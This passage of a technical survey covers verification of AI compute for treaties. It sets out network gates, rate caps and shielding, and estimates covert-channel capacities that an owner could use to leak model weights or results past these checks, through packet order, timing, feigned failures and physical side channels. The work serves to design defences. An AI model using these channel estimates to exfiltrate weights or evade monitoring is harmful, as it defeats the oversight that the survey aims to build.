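Hashes can reveal the owner's data if each one covers too little text. If each hash covered a single token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up which token produced each hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover up to about seven tokens of ordinary text from a hash in a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over many packets.

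The owner must also keep the original data for as long as the inspector may ask for them. For 100,000 accelerators, Cankaya and colleagues estimate up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and the real figure should be lower because they assume very wasteful packaging of each token.

### Tested only in simulation

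Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it with a Python program that handled about 39 Mbit/s. They estimate that 100,000 accelerators serving customers at full capacity would send about 40 gigabytes a second, which is roughly 8,000 times what the program handled.

In 2020, researchers built an active warden for 100 Gbit/s links from a programmable network switch, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. But in the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects that a treaty would need a warden that is harder to tamper with, such as one hardwired into a purpose-made circuit, though nobody has built a hardwired one yet.

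The device's position also limits what it can do. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* explains that the device stops an owner from exporting the results of a forbidden job, but not from running it. It also does little about incoming messages, because customers' prompts can contain almost anything and are hard to rewrite without changing their meaning. Wardens on the links between servers would catch more, but the delay they add would slow the chips.

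### What could still get through

Re-timing removes the tiny differences in spacing that can otherwise carry about one bit per packet, but the owner can still vary how many packets leave in each 10-millisecond window. Cankaya and colleagues assume a 100 Gbit/s link and 200-byte packets, so a window has room for

100 × 10⁹ × 0.01 ÷ (200 × 8) = 625,000 packets.

The number of packets can therefore carry log₂ 625,000 ≈ 19 bits per window. With 100 windows a second, that is 1.9 kbit/s. A data centre that needed four such links could leak four times as much.

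A longer window reduces the leak almost in proportion. With 100-millisecond windows, each count could carry about 23 bits, but there would be only ten counts a second, or about 230 bits per second in total. The drawback is that packets could wait up to a tenth of a second.

Packet order is a much larger channel. The owner controls all the outgoing connections and can choose which one sends next. With 1,000 connections open, each choice could carry up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. At 62.5 million packets a second, that is about 620 Mbit/s. The owner also runs the front-end gateway just outside the device, so they could read the signal there without an accomplice on the internet.

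Cankaya and colleagues propose closing both channels by having the warden send a fixed number of packets for each connection in every window, always in the same order. The owner could then signal only by opening and closing connections. They expect the fixed schedule to reduce the leak substantially but give no figure.

The leak from closing times could still be significant at a busy site. Suppose 1,000 connections close every second, and the owner can delay each closing by up to a second without arousing suspicion. If each closing could fall in any of 100 windows, the capacity would be 1,000 × log₂ 100, or about 6.6 kbit/s. If the warden let connections close only once a second, the owner would have at most two choices for each closing, and the capacity would fall to at most 1 kbit/s.

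The owner can also cut answers short and blame broken hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, unexpected failures occurred about once in every 50,000 hours of accelerator time. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have

200,000 × 24 ÷ 50,000 = 96 failures a day.

If each failure interrupts one answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the stopping point can carry about 13 bits (log₂ 8,000). At 96 failures a day, that is 1,248 bits, which Cankaya and colleagues round to 1 kbit.

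This estimate leaves out the choice of which answer to interrupt. At full capacity the cluster would produce about 35 trillion tokens a day, so a partner who could watch all of them would learn up to 45 bits from each failure. The total would still be only about 4 kbit a day. The inspector could also look for unusual failure rates, and the warden could add fake failures to garble the message.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the owner could hide data in the model's outputs themselves at 40 Mbit/s. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that inference is exactly reproducible if the owner logs enough details of the set-up, which would shrink this channel.

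| Channel | Capacity | Time to leak a 70-gigabyte model | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet order, 1,000 connections | 620 Mbit/s | 15 minutes | Fix the order |
| Model outputs, worst case | 40 Mbit/s | 4 hours | Make inference reproducible |
| Closing of connections, 1,000 a second | 6.6 kbit/s | 2.7 years | Allow closings only at set times |
| Packet counts, one link | 1.9 kbit/s | 9 years | Fix the number per connection |
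| Feigned failures | 1 kbit a day | 1.5 million years | Check failure rates, add fake failures |

### Physical paths around the gate

These estimates assume that the owner has no other way to get data out. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists physical paths that bypass a gate, including radio waves, hidden optical fibres, sound, power cables, cooling water and people carrying storage devices. Some need no special equipment. In one experiment, researchers sent 100 kbit/s through 15 centimetres of concrete using the radio emissions of ordinary memory chips. MIRI proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight server racks, with filters on the power cables, a break in the column of cooling water, sensors, and jammers to mask any remaining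 signals. Filters alone would not be enough, because by MIRI's figures the low frequencies they let through could carry 0.6 to 4.3 Mbit/s per group. The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. That estimate is uncertain, partly because manufacturers make most suitable power filters by hand, and it excludes guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden transmitters could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The proposal is based on three weeks of research, and MIRI expects parties to a treaty to want to build and attack a prototype before trusting it.

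### The case for tolerating a few kilobits per second

The shielding is this cheap because MIRI does not try to stop every leak. It aims to keep the total below about 10 kbit/s, on the grounds that such a slow channel is nearly useless for large AI projects. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 560 billion bits. At 5 kbit/s, moving it would take

560 × 10⁹ ÷ 5,000 = 112 million seconds,

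or about three and a half years, by which time it would probably be obsolete. Anthropic limits uploads from its own systems for the same reason, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, in *Defending against model weight exfiltration*.

The argument is even stronger for training a model across several sites. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate that workers training a 671-billion-parameter model in the usual way would each send about 1.3 terabytes of gradients per step. At 5 kbit/s, one step would take 68 years. They also tested a method that exchanges updates only once every 500 steps. Two servers training a much smaller model this way still exchanged about 100 gigabytes, which would take five years at 5 kbit/s.

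MIRI also assumes a "covert adversary", an owner who will cheat only if the risk of detection is low. This owner fails if the inspector detects cheating even once, so the inspector can add imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk. But the inspector has to be able to tell cheating from an accident. Cankaya points out that deterrence is weaker if the owner can plausibly blame a fault, and that a treaty might collapse if the inspector treated every fault as cheating.

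The figure of three and a half years also depends on the limit applying to the whole data centre. MIRI's estimate is for each rack or group of racks. A group of eight racks would hold 576 accelerators, so a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have about 174 such groups. If each group leaked a different part of the same model at 5 kbit/s, the total would be 870 kbit/s, and the whole model could leak from the groups in about a week. The owner would still have to collect the pieces and get them past the building's guards and the gate at its edge.

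### Small secrets

Even a limit of 5 kbit/s for the whole building would not protect small amounts of data. The table compares that limit with the 1 kbit a day that an owner might leak by faking failures.

| Secret | Size | Time at 5 kbit/s | Time at 1 kbit a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.05 seconds | 6 hours |
| Small training update | 1 kilobyte | 1.6 seconds | 8 days |
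| One page of text | 3 kilobytes | 5 seconds | 24 days |
| 100-page report | 300 kilobytes | 8 minutes | 6.6 years |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years | 1.5 million years |

A leaked key matters most when someone is stealing from the chip's owner. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, warn that a slow leak from a compromised server could still expose secrets as small as a key. An owner trying to evade a treaty already has the keys and is more likely to want the results of forbidden work.

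Those results may be short. At 5 kbit/s, an owner could send out 54 megabytes a day, or about 18,000 pages of plain text. That would be far too little for a secret chatbot service with millions of users, but plenty for the results of a research project that used thousands of accelerators for months, such as a chemical formula, a software vulnerability or a design for a better training method.

Some improvements to a model are small too. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes training updates that are often smaller than 1 kilobyte and perform nearly as well as adjusting the whole model. An owner with a copy of the original model elsewhere could train it secretly behind the gate and send out only the update, in under two seconds at 5 kbit/s. Updates this small worked only with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and only on large models.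 Even so, an owner can need to export far less data than the model's size suggests.

MIRI's limit is therefore reasonable for stopping the transfer of whole models and training across sites, but too high to stop an owner from exporting short results. Lowering it enough to prevent that may not be practical, since even at 1 bit per second, the Defense Department's old limit for covert channels, a page of text would take less than seven hours to send. Cankaya and colleagues also think that trying to eliminate every bit of leakage is probably futile, and regard secret computation with short results as the main remaining risk.

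One way to limit what the owner can signal is to check the computation as well as the traffic. If the inspector can account for all the accelerators' time, the owner has no forbidden results to send. The accounting would have to be precise, because 1% of the time of 100,000 accelerators equals 1,000 accelerators working full time on a secret project.

The inspector could also have the machines' memory wiped regularly by having it filled with random data, then request random samples to confirm that nothing else is there. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of racks and hours for its drives. With a weekly wipe and a limit of 5 kbit/s, the owner could export at most 378 megabytes of any secret result before the wipe erased the rest. That is too little to export a whole large model trained in secret, but enough to export a report.

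### Leaks to the inspector

A leak of a few kilobits per second would be far too much in the other direction, from the owner to the inspector. The secure facility that reruns the owner's computations handles model weights and customers' data on equipment the inspector controls, and Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter there.

Arms control offers a precedent. During the Cold War, the United States considered moving its missiles among many silos so that the Soviet Union would not know which ones to attack. Monitoring devices would let the Soviets count the missiles without learning where they were. According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons realised that the Soviets could design the cryptography to hide extra information, such as a missile's location, in the devices' replies. With 1,000 silos,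 ten bits would identify one. The US National Security Agency accepted that this would work in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent.

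## Rate caps and constant-rate traffic on accelerator links

A constant-rate tunnel like those RFC 9347 describes could hide the bursts of a training run as well as an office's activity. A research system called IOValve already sends constant-rate traffic between servers, but the links between chips are much faster and much more sensitive to delay.

### IOValve

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that rents cloud servers to train a model on confidential data. The training software comes from many outside sources and is too large for the company to check, so some of it may be malicious. The paper assumes that this software and all the cloud provider's software, including the software that controls its switches, are hostile, but that the provider's hardware and its guards can be trusted.

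Their defence is a programmable network card, NVIDIA's BlueField-3, which has its own processor and memory. It is the server's only connection to the network, and it ignores administrative commands from the server. The customer supplies the card's code and can check remotely that the card is running it. The card lets the server communicate only with the customer's own machines and a fixed list of partner servers.

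Data travels from one server to another as follows:

1. The untrusted software leaves data in a buffer in the server's main memory.
2. The card copies the data into its own memory, which the server cannot reach.
3. At fixed intervals, the card sends a unit of fixed size, 256 kilobytes in most of the tests, to the partner's card. It pads a unit that is only partly full, and sends a dummy if no data are waiting or the partner has no room.
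4. The card encrypts everything with IPsec, so an observer cannot tell real units from dummies.
5. The receiving card ignores the dummies and copies the real data into its own server's memory.

Each pair of servers keeps one connection open for as long as the system runs, because a malicious program could otherwise signal by opening and closing connections.

The second step closes a timing channel. An ordinary network card reads data straight from the server's main memory, and a program can slow those reads by keeping the memory busy. When Lee and colleagues tried this, the average time for a small transfer rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, which an observer could easily detect. With the data in the card's own memory, it rose only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds. Flooding the PCIe connection slowed ordinary transfers by 20% and IOValve's by 0.85%.

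Lee and colleagues treat the remaining differences as noise, which may be slightly too generous. In the PCIe test, the distributions of times with and without flooding differed by up to 9 percentage points. With 1,000 independent measurements of each, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tries. A slow drift between the two runs could have caused it. If it was a real signal, an observer who timed one transfer could correctly judge whether flooding was present 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and would learn about 0.006 bits per transfer. These tests did not use the fixed schedule, which might hide the difference completely.

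The overhead tests used two servers joined by a 100 Gbit/s cable, each with one NVIDIA P40, an old GPU. Fine-tuning Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters took 2.1% to 4.1% longer. Batch inference, in which a model answers many prompts together, produced 1.4% fewer tokens per second at its fastest setting and up to 8.5% fewer at others. Network throughput fell by 17% to 39%, and the delay for a single message rose by at least 77%. The jobs slowed down much less than the network because they spent most of their time computing.

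A modern accelerator computes much faster than a P40, so it would probably spend a larger share of its time waiting for the network. If a job spent 30% of its time on exchanges that could not overlap with computing, the same loss of throughput would make the job take 6% to 19% longer. The fine-tuning test also trained only a small set of added parameters, so it exchanged less data than full training would. The 2% to 4% figure is therefore good evidence for this kind of fine-tuning but weak evidence for large training runs.

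Lee and colleagues consider IOValve less suitable for chatbots. The lengths of prompts and answers are hard to predict, so the fixed units would have to be large, and most of them would be nearly empty.

IOValve would also need changes before it could constrain a chip's owner. It stops malicious software from signalling to outsiders, but the customer chooses the partner servers and holds the keys. A regulator would have to control the list of partners and make sure that the owner did not install a second network card, which Lee and colleagues exclude as a physical attack. They also rejected putting a separate box in the cable, because such a box usually serves several servers and belongs to the cloud provider, and a server could congest it by flooding it with packets. An inline gate would have to be fast enough to process everything a server could send.

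### Buffering and delay on NVLink

A gate that re-times traffic has to store it first. If it holds packets for 10 milliseconds, as the Secure Gateway Device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* might, the memory it needs depends on the speed of the link. An H100's NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes a second over both directions, or 450 each way, so the gate needs

450 × 0.01 = 4.5 GB

of memory for each direction.

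| Link | Speed each way | Memory to hold 10 ms each way |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s Ethernet | 12.5 GB/s | 125 MB |
| H100 PCIe | 64 GB/s | 640 MB |
| H100 NVLink | 450 GB/s | 4.5 GB |
| Rubin NVLink | 1,800 GB/s | 18 GB |

Finding 9 GB of memory for an H100 is easy, but the memory would also have to be fast. The gate writes and reads every byte once, which comes to 1,800 gigabytes a second for both directions combined. That is more than half the speed of the H100's own memory, which is among the most expensive parts of the chip.

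Delay is a more serious problem, because many exchanges between chips depend on earlier ones. With tensor parallelism, for example, a chip cannot start the next part of a layer until it has the other chips' results. If a training step has 200 exchanges that must happen one after another, and each arrives 10 milliseconds late, the step takes

200 × 0.01 = 2 seconds

longer. For a step that normally lasts 10 seconds, this is a 20% slowdown, the most that Petrie and Aarne thought developers would tolerate even with high-level political support.

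Inference would slow down far more if the model were split across gated chips. The 80-layer model described earlier needs 160 exchanges per token, so the gates would add 1.6 seconds per token. A token normally takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

The same gate does little harm at the edge of a data centre. The chips start on the next token without waiting for the last one to reach the customer, so the delay does not build up and the whole answer arrives 10 milliseconds late. The gate also has much less traffic to store. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs serving a chatbot produce 385,000 tokens a second at 250 bytes each, most of it formatting. This is 0.77 Gbit/s, and 10 milliseconds of it fits in one megabyte. The links that connect the same 256 GPUs to other groups can carry about 205,000 Gbit/s.

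A gate on NVLink could hold packets for 10 microseconds instead of 10 milliseconds. It would then need only 4.5 megabytes of buffer each way, and 200 exchanges would add only 2 milliseconds of delay. But if the gate sends no filler, an untrusted sender can signal by varying the number of packets in each window, and the shorter hold raises the number of windows from 100 to 100,000 a second. With 256-byte packets, the capacity of this channel rises from about 2.4 kbit/s to 1.4 Mbit/s. Filling every window to the same level closes the channel whatever the window's length, so constant filler is a better choice than a long delay on a fast link.

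The amount of filler a link needs depends on how uneven the traffic is. The worker in the all-reduce example sends 245 GB in about five seconds. If a step lasts 10 seconds, a link that constantly runs at 50 GB/s sends 500 GB per step, about half of it filler. Running the link at half that speed would remove nearly all the filler, but the exchange would then take about 10 seconds. Unless the chips could compute at the same time, the step would grow to about 15 seconds. Filler takes capacity from other jobs on shared switches, but on a cable that only two chips use, it displaces no other traffic and mainly uses extra power.

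### Caps that allow inference but not large-scale training

Some proposals use the difference between training and inference traffic to restrict what an owner can do. Copies of a model that are training together must keep combining their gradients, while copies that are answering customers do not need to communicate with each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore identifies the fast links between accelerators as an important point for verification. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Kulp and co-authors first proposed a limit on these links in 2024, with what they called a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but cannot easily be connected to other chips.

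Sarbakysh and Moskvin, working with MIRI's governance team, estimate that a worker training a large model sends about 100,000 times more data per second than a rack serving the model to customers. If a 671-billion-parameter model takes 10 seconds per training step, each worker has to send about 130 gigabytes of gradients a second. A rack of 72 GPUs serving the model handles at most 10,000 tokens a second per GPU, which is 1.4 megabytes a second at two bytes per token.

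Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea of a rate cap on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second when training two small language models and about 10 kilobytes a second when answering text questions. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes a second with one request every two seconds, and video generation produced less traffic because it took longer to compute. They concluded that a cap of 1 megabyte a second would allow all of these inference workloads and make ordinary training impractically slow.

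That number would need adjusting for real data centres. It is below their own estimate for a busy 72-GPU rack, and doubling the number of image requests might push traffic above it even on the test servers. The estimate of two bytes per token also assumes that other equipment adds the formatting outside the cap. At Cankaya's 250 bytes per token, the rack would need 180 megabytes a second.

Loading a model is another problem, since a 140-gigabyte model would take 39 hours to transfer at 1 megabyte a second. One solution is to copy the model to a server that the verifier trusts, check that the owner is allowed to run it, and then send it in at full speed.

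The test system was only software on the owner's servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an owner could easily falsify its readings. A limit in separate hardware would be harder to evade. They report that the engineering firm Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses network cards to limit the bandwidth of each tray, a removable unit that holds some of a rack's chips. A limiter only has to count bytes and hold back the excess, so a network card is probably fast enough.

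Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more elaborate design, which nobody has built yet. It has three main parts:

- The owner divides the chips into "pods", each just large enough to run the largest permitted model. A pod might be one rack of 72 GPUs.
- A device at the edge of each pod limits traffic to 1 Gbit/s, or 125 megabytes a second, in each direction, averaged over a minute.
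- A router sends each customer's request to a random pod. Pods cannot contact each other directly.

The cap is 125 times as high as Sarbakysh and Moskvin's, mainly to leave room for images and other large requests. The requirement that a pod run only inference burdens developers the most. If a model calls for a web search or a program, equipment outside the pod has to run it and send back the result as a new request.

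A cap at either level does little to stop an owner from exporting results. At 125 megabytes a second, the owner could move a 70-gigabyte model out of a pod in just over nine minutes.

### Training with little communication

The main objection to these caps is that some training methods need much less communication. One is DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model between exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested it with an exchange only every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

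Detecting a burst does not by itself prevent the training. At 1 megabyte a second, the original 10 terabytes would take about four months to send, but DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours. Judging by its traffic, the uncapped run seems to have lasted about an hour and a half, so DiLoCo under the cap would be roughly 20 times slower. If a second alert were set for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, the owner would need 50 hours to avoid detection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that reasonable limits would slow training by a factor of, for example, 100. The results could be very different with larger models and more servers.

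In response to DiLoCo, Lucid Computing argues that each group must hold a complete copy of the model. The company assumes that the largest current models have about 6 trillion parameters and considers training one with 60 trillion. Training it would need at least 480 terabytes of memory, but a pod has only 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. Each copy would therefore span about 36 pods, or 16 if the owner also used the pods' slower memory, and the constant traffic within each copy would have to cross the capped links.

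Another method, SWARM, avoids this requirement by giving each group only one stage of the model, as in pipeline parallelism. Random routing is meant to defeat SWARM, because a pod cannot choose which pod receives its output. Lucid Computing estimates that the cap and random routing together would slow training about 1,500-fold. In its estimate, a pod could process 12,000 training tokens a second without a cap. With 16 stages, each token crosses between pods 30 times, 15 forwards and 15 backwards, and carries about 33 kilobytes each time, or about 1 megabyte in total. The cap therefore allows 127 tokens a second, a 94-fold slowdown. Only one pod in 16 holds the right stage, so random routing wastes 15 of every 16 deliveries and multiplies the slowdown by 16. If the owner can compress the data to a quarter of its size, the combined slowdown falls to about 370-fold.

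Lucid Computing used an AI research tool to produce these estimates and plans to test the design on a partner's cluster. The arithmetic is correct, but the results depend on the cap and the routing. A 10 Gbit/s cap would make every slowdown ten times smaller. If the owner could choose which pods shared a router, the slowdown might fall to about 25-fold, so the company wants auditors to assign pods to routers at random and reassign them regularly.

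The design also protects much less against training smaller models. If a model fits in one pod, the owner can train it there without using a capped link. Even across two pods, the 100 gigabytes in the DiLoCo test would take only 13 minutes to send at 1 Gbit/s. Lucid Computing aims only to prevent the owner from training models larger than those the pods are built to run, and leaves the rest to a later system that would recompute the owner's results.

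Reinforcement learning may be the hardest case. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that bandwidth caps alone might hardly slow it, because much of the work is inference, and that verifiers would also need to account for over 95% of computation, wipe memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs very accurately. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning and acknowledge that their cap might not stop it.

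### Hiding traffic from outsiders while letting a verifier check it

A simple cap works with constant-rate traffic. If a rack always sends 1 megabyte a second, a verifier can confirm from outside that it obeys the cap, and an outsider cannot tell how busy it is. Filler also uses little bandwidth at such a low rate. But the verifier must assume that the whole megabyte could be real data. The text service in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test needed only about 10 kilobytes a second, so a verifier who could measure the real traffic could set a limit nearly 100 times lower.

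Constant traffic causes more trouble for a verifier who has no rate cap and classifies jobs by their traffic patterns. If every link between servers always carries 3 gigabytes a second, training and inference look the same, and the verifier cannot tell whether the owner is protecting trade secrets or hiding a forbidden training run.

The verifier can keep this evidence by placing a gate where the data are still in plaintext. The gate checks the data, then pads and encrypts them before sending them on. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor also has access to the chip's data, which could include a model's parameters and customers' prompts. They therefore require automatic checks that do not reveal details of the model to auditors, and a design that third parties can verify has no hidden means of surveillance or control. A backdoor in the gate could still expose all the owner's data that crossed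 the link.

Checking the contents of a fast link is also hard. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that a BlueField-3 card, built for 400 Gbit/s links, could compute fingerprints of network traffic at only about 162 Gbit/s, because each packet had to cross the card's memory twice. A server with 32 processor cores could keep up with a 400 Gbit/s link if the packets were long enough, but a data centre would need roughly one such server for every link. An H100's NVLink carries 3,600 Gbit/s in each direction, nine times as much as a 400 Gbit/s link.

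A less intrusive gate could count the real bytes before adding filler, without examining their contents. Even the count is sensitive, since a verifier could use it to estimate a model's size, as in the all-reduce example. The gate could instead report only whether the total stayed under an agreed limit. The owner would then reveal very little, but the verifier could not investigate a suspicious result.

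Encryption inside the chips complicates every method that examines the traffic's contents. Cankaya notes that most accelerators' links are still unencrypted, and that an operator who holds the keys can give them to a secure facility after a session ends. With confidential computing, the keys may never leave the chips, so neither the owner nor the manufacturer can decrypt a recording later. A gate would then have to read the traffic as it passes, which adds cost and delay if the gate must decrypt and re-encrypt everything.

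| Arrangement | What an outsider with a tap learns | What the verifier can check | What the owner risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption only | Size, timing and volume of the traffic | Traffic patterns | Rivals may infer the type of job and the model's size |
| Encryption at a constant rate | The rate and the addresses | That traffic stays under the rate | Very little |
| Gate counts real bytes, then pads | The rate and the addresses | Real volume, or whether it stays under a limit | A detailed count may reveal the model's size |
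| Gate reads plaintext, then pads | The rate and the addresses | Contents and patterns | A dishonest gate could steal everything |
| Gate records hashes, then pads | The rate and the addresses | Samples of the contents, later | The facility that checks the samples could leak them |

The choice between these arrangements also limits which rules a treaty can contain, since *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* expects the rules that countries negotiate to depend largely on what they can verify. A constant-rate cap may be enough to enforce a ban on very large training runs, but it cannot enforce a rule about which models an owner may run, because two models can answer customers' questions with the same amount of traffic. To enforce that rule, the verifier would need plaintext or hashes.
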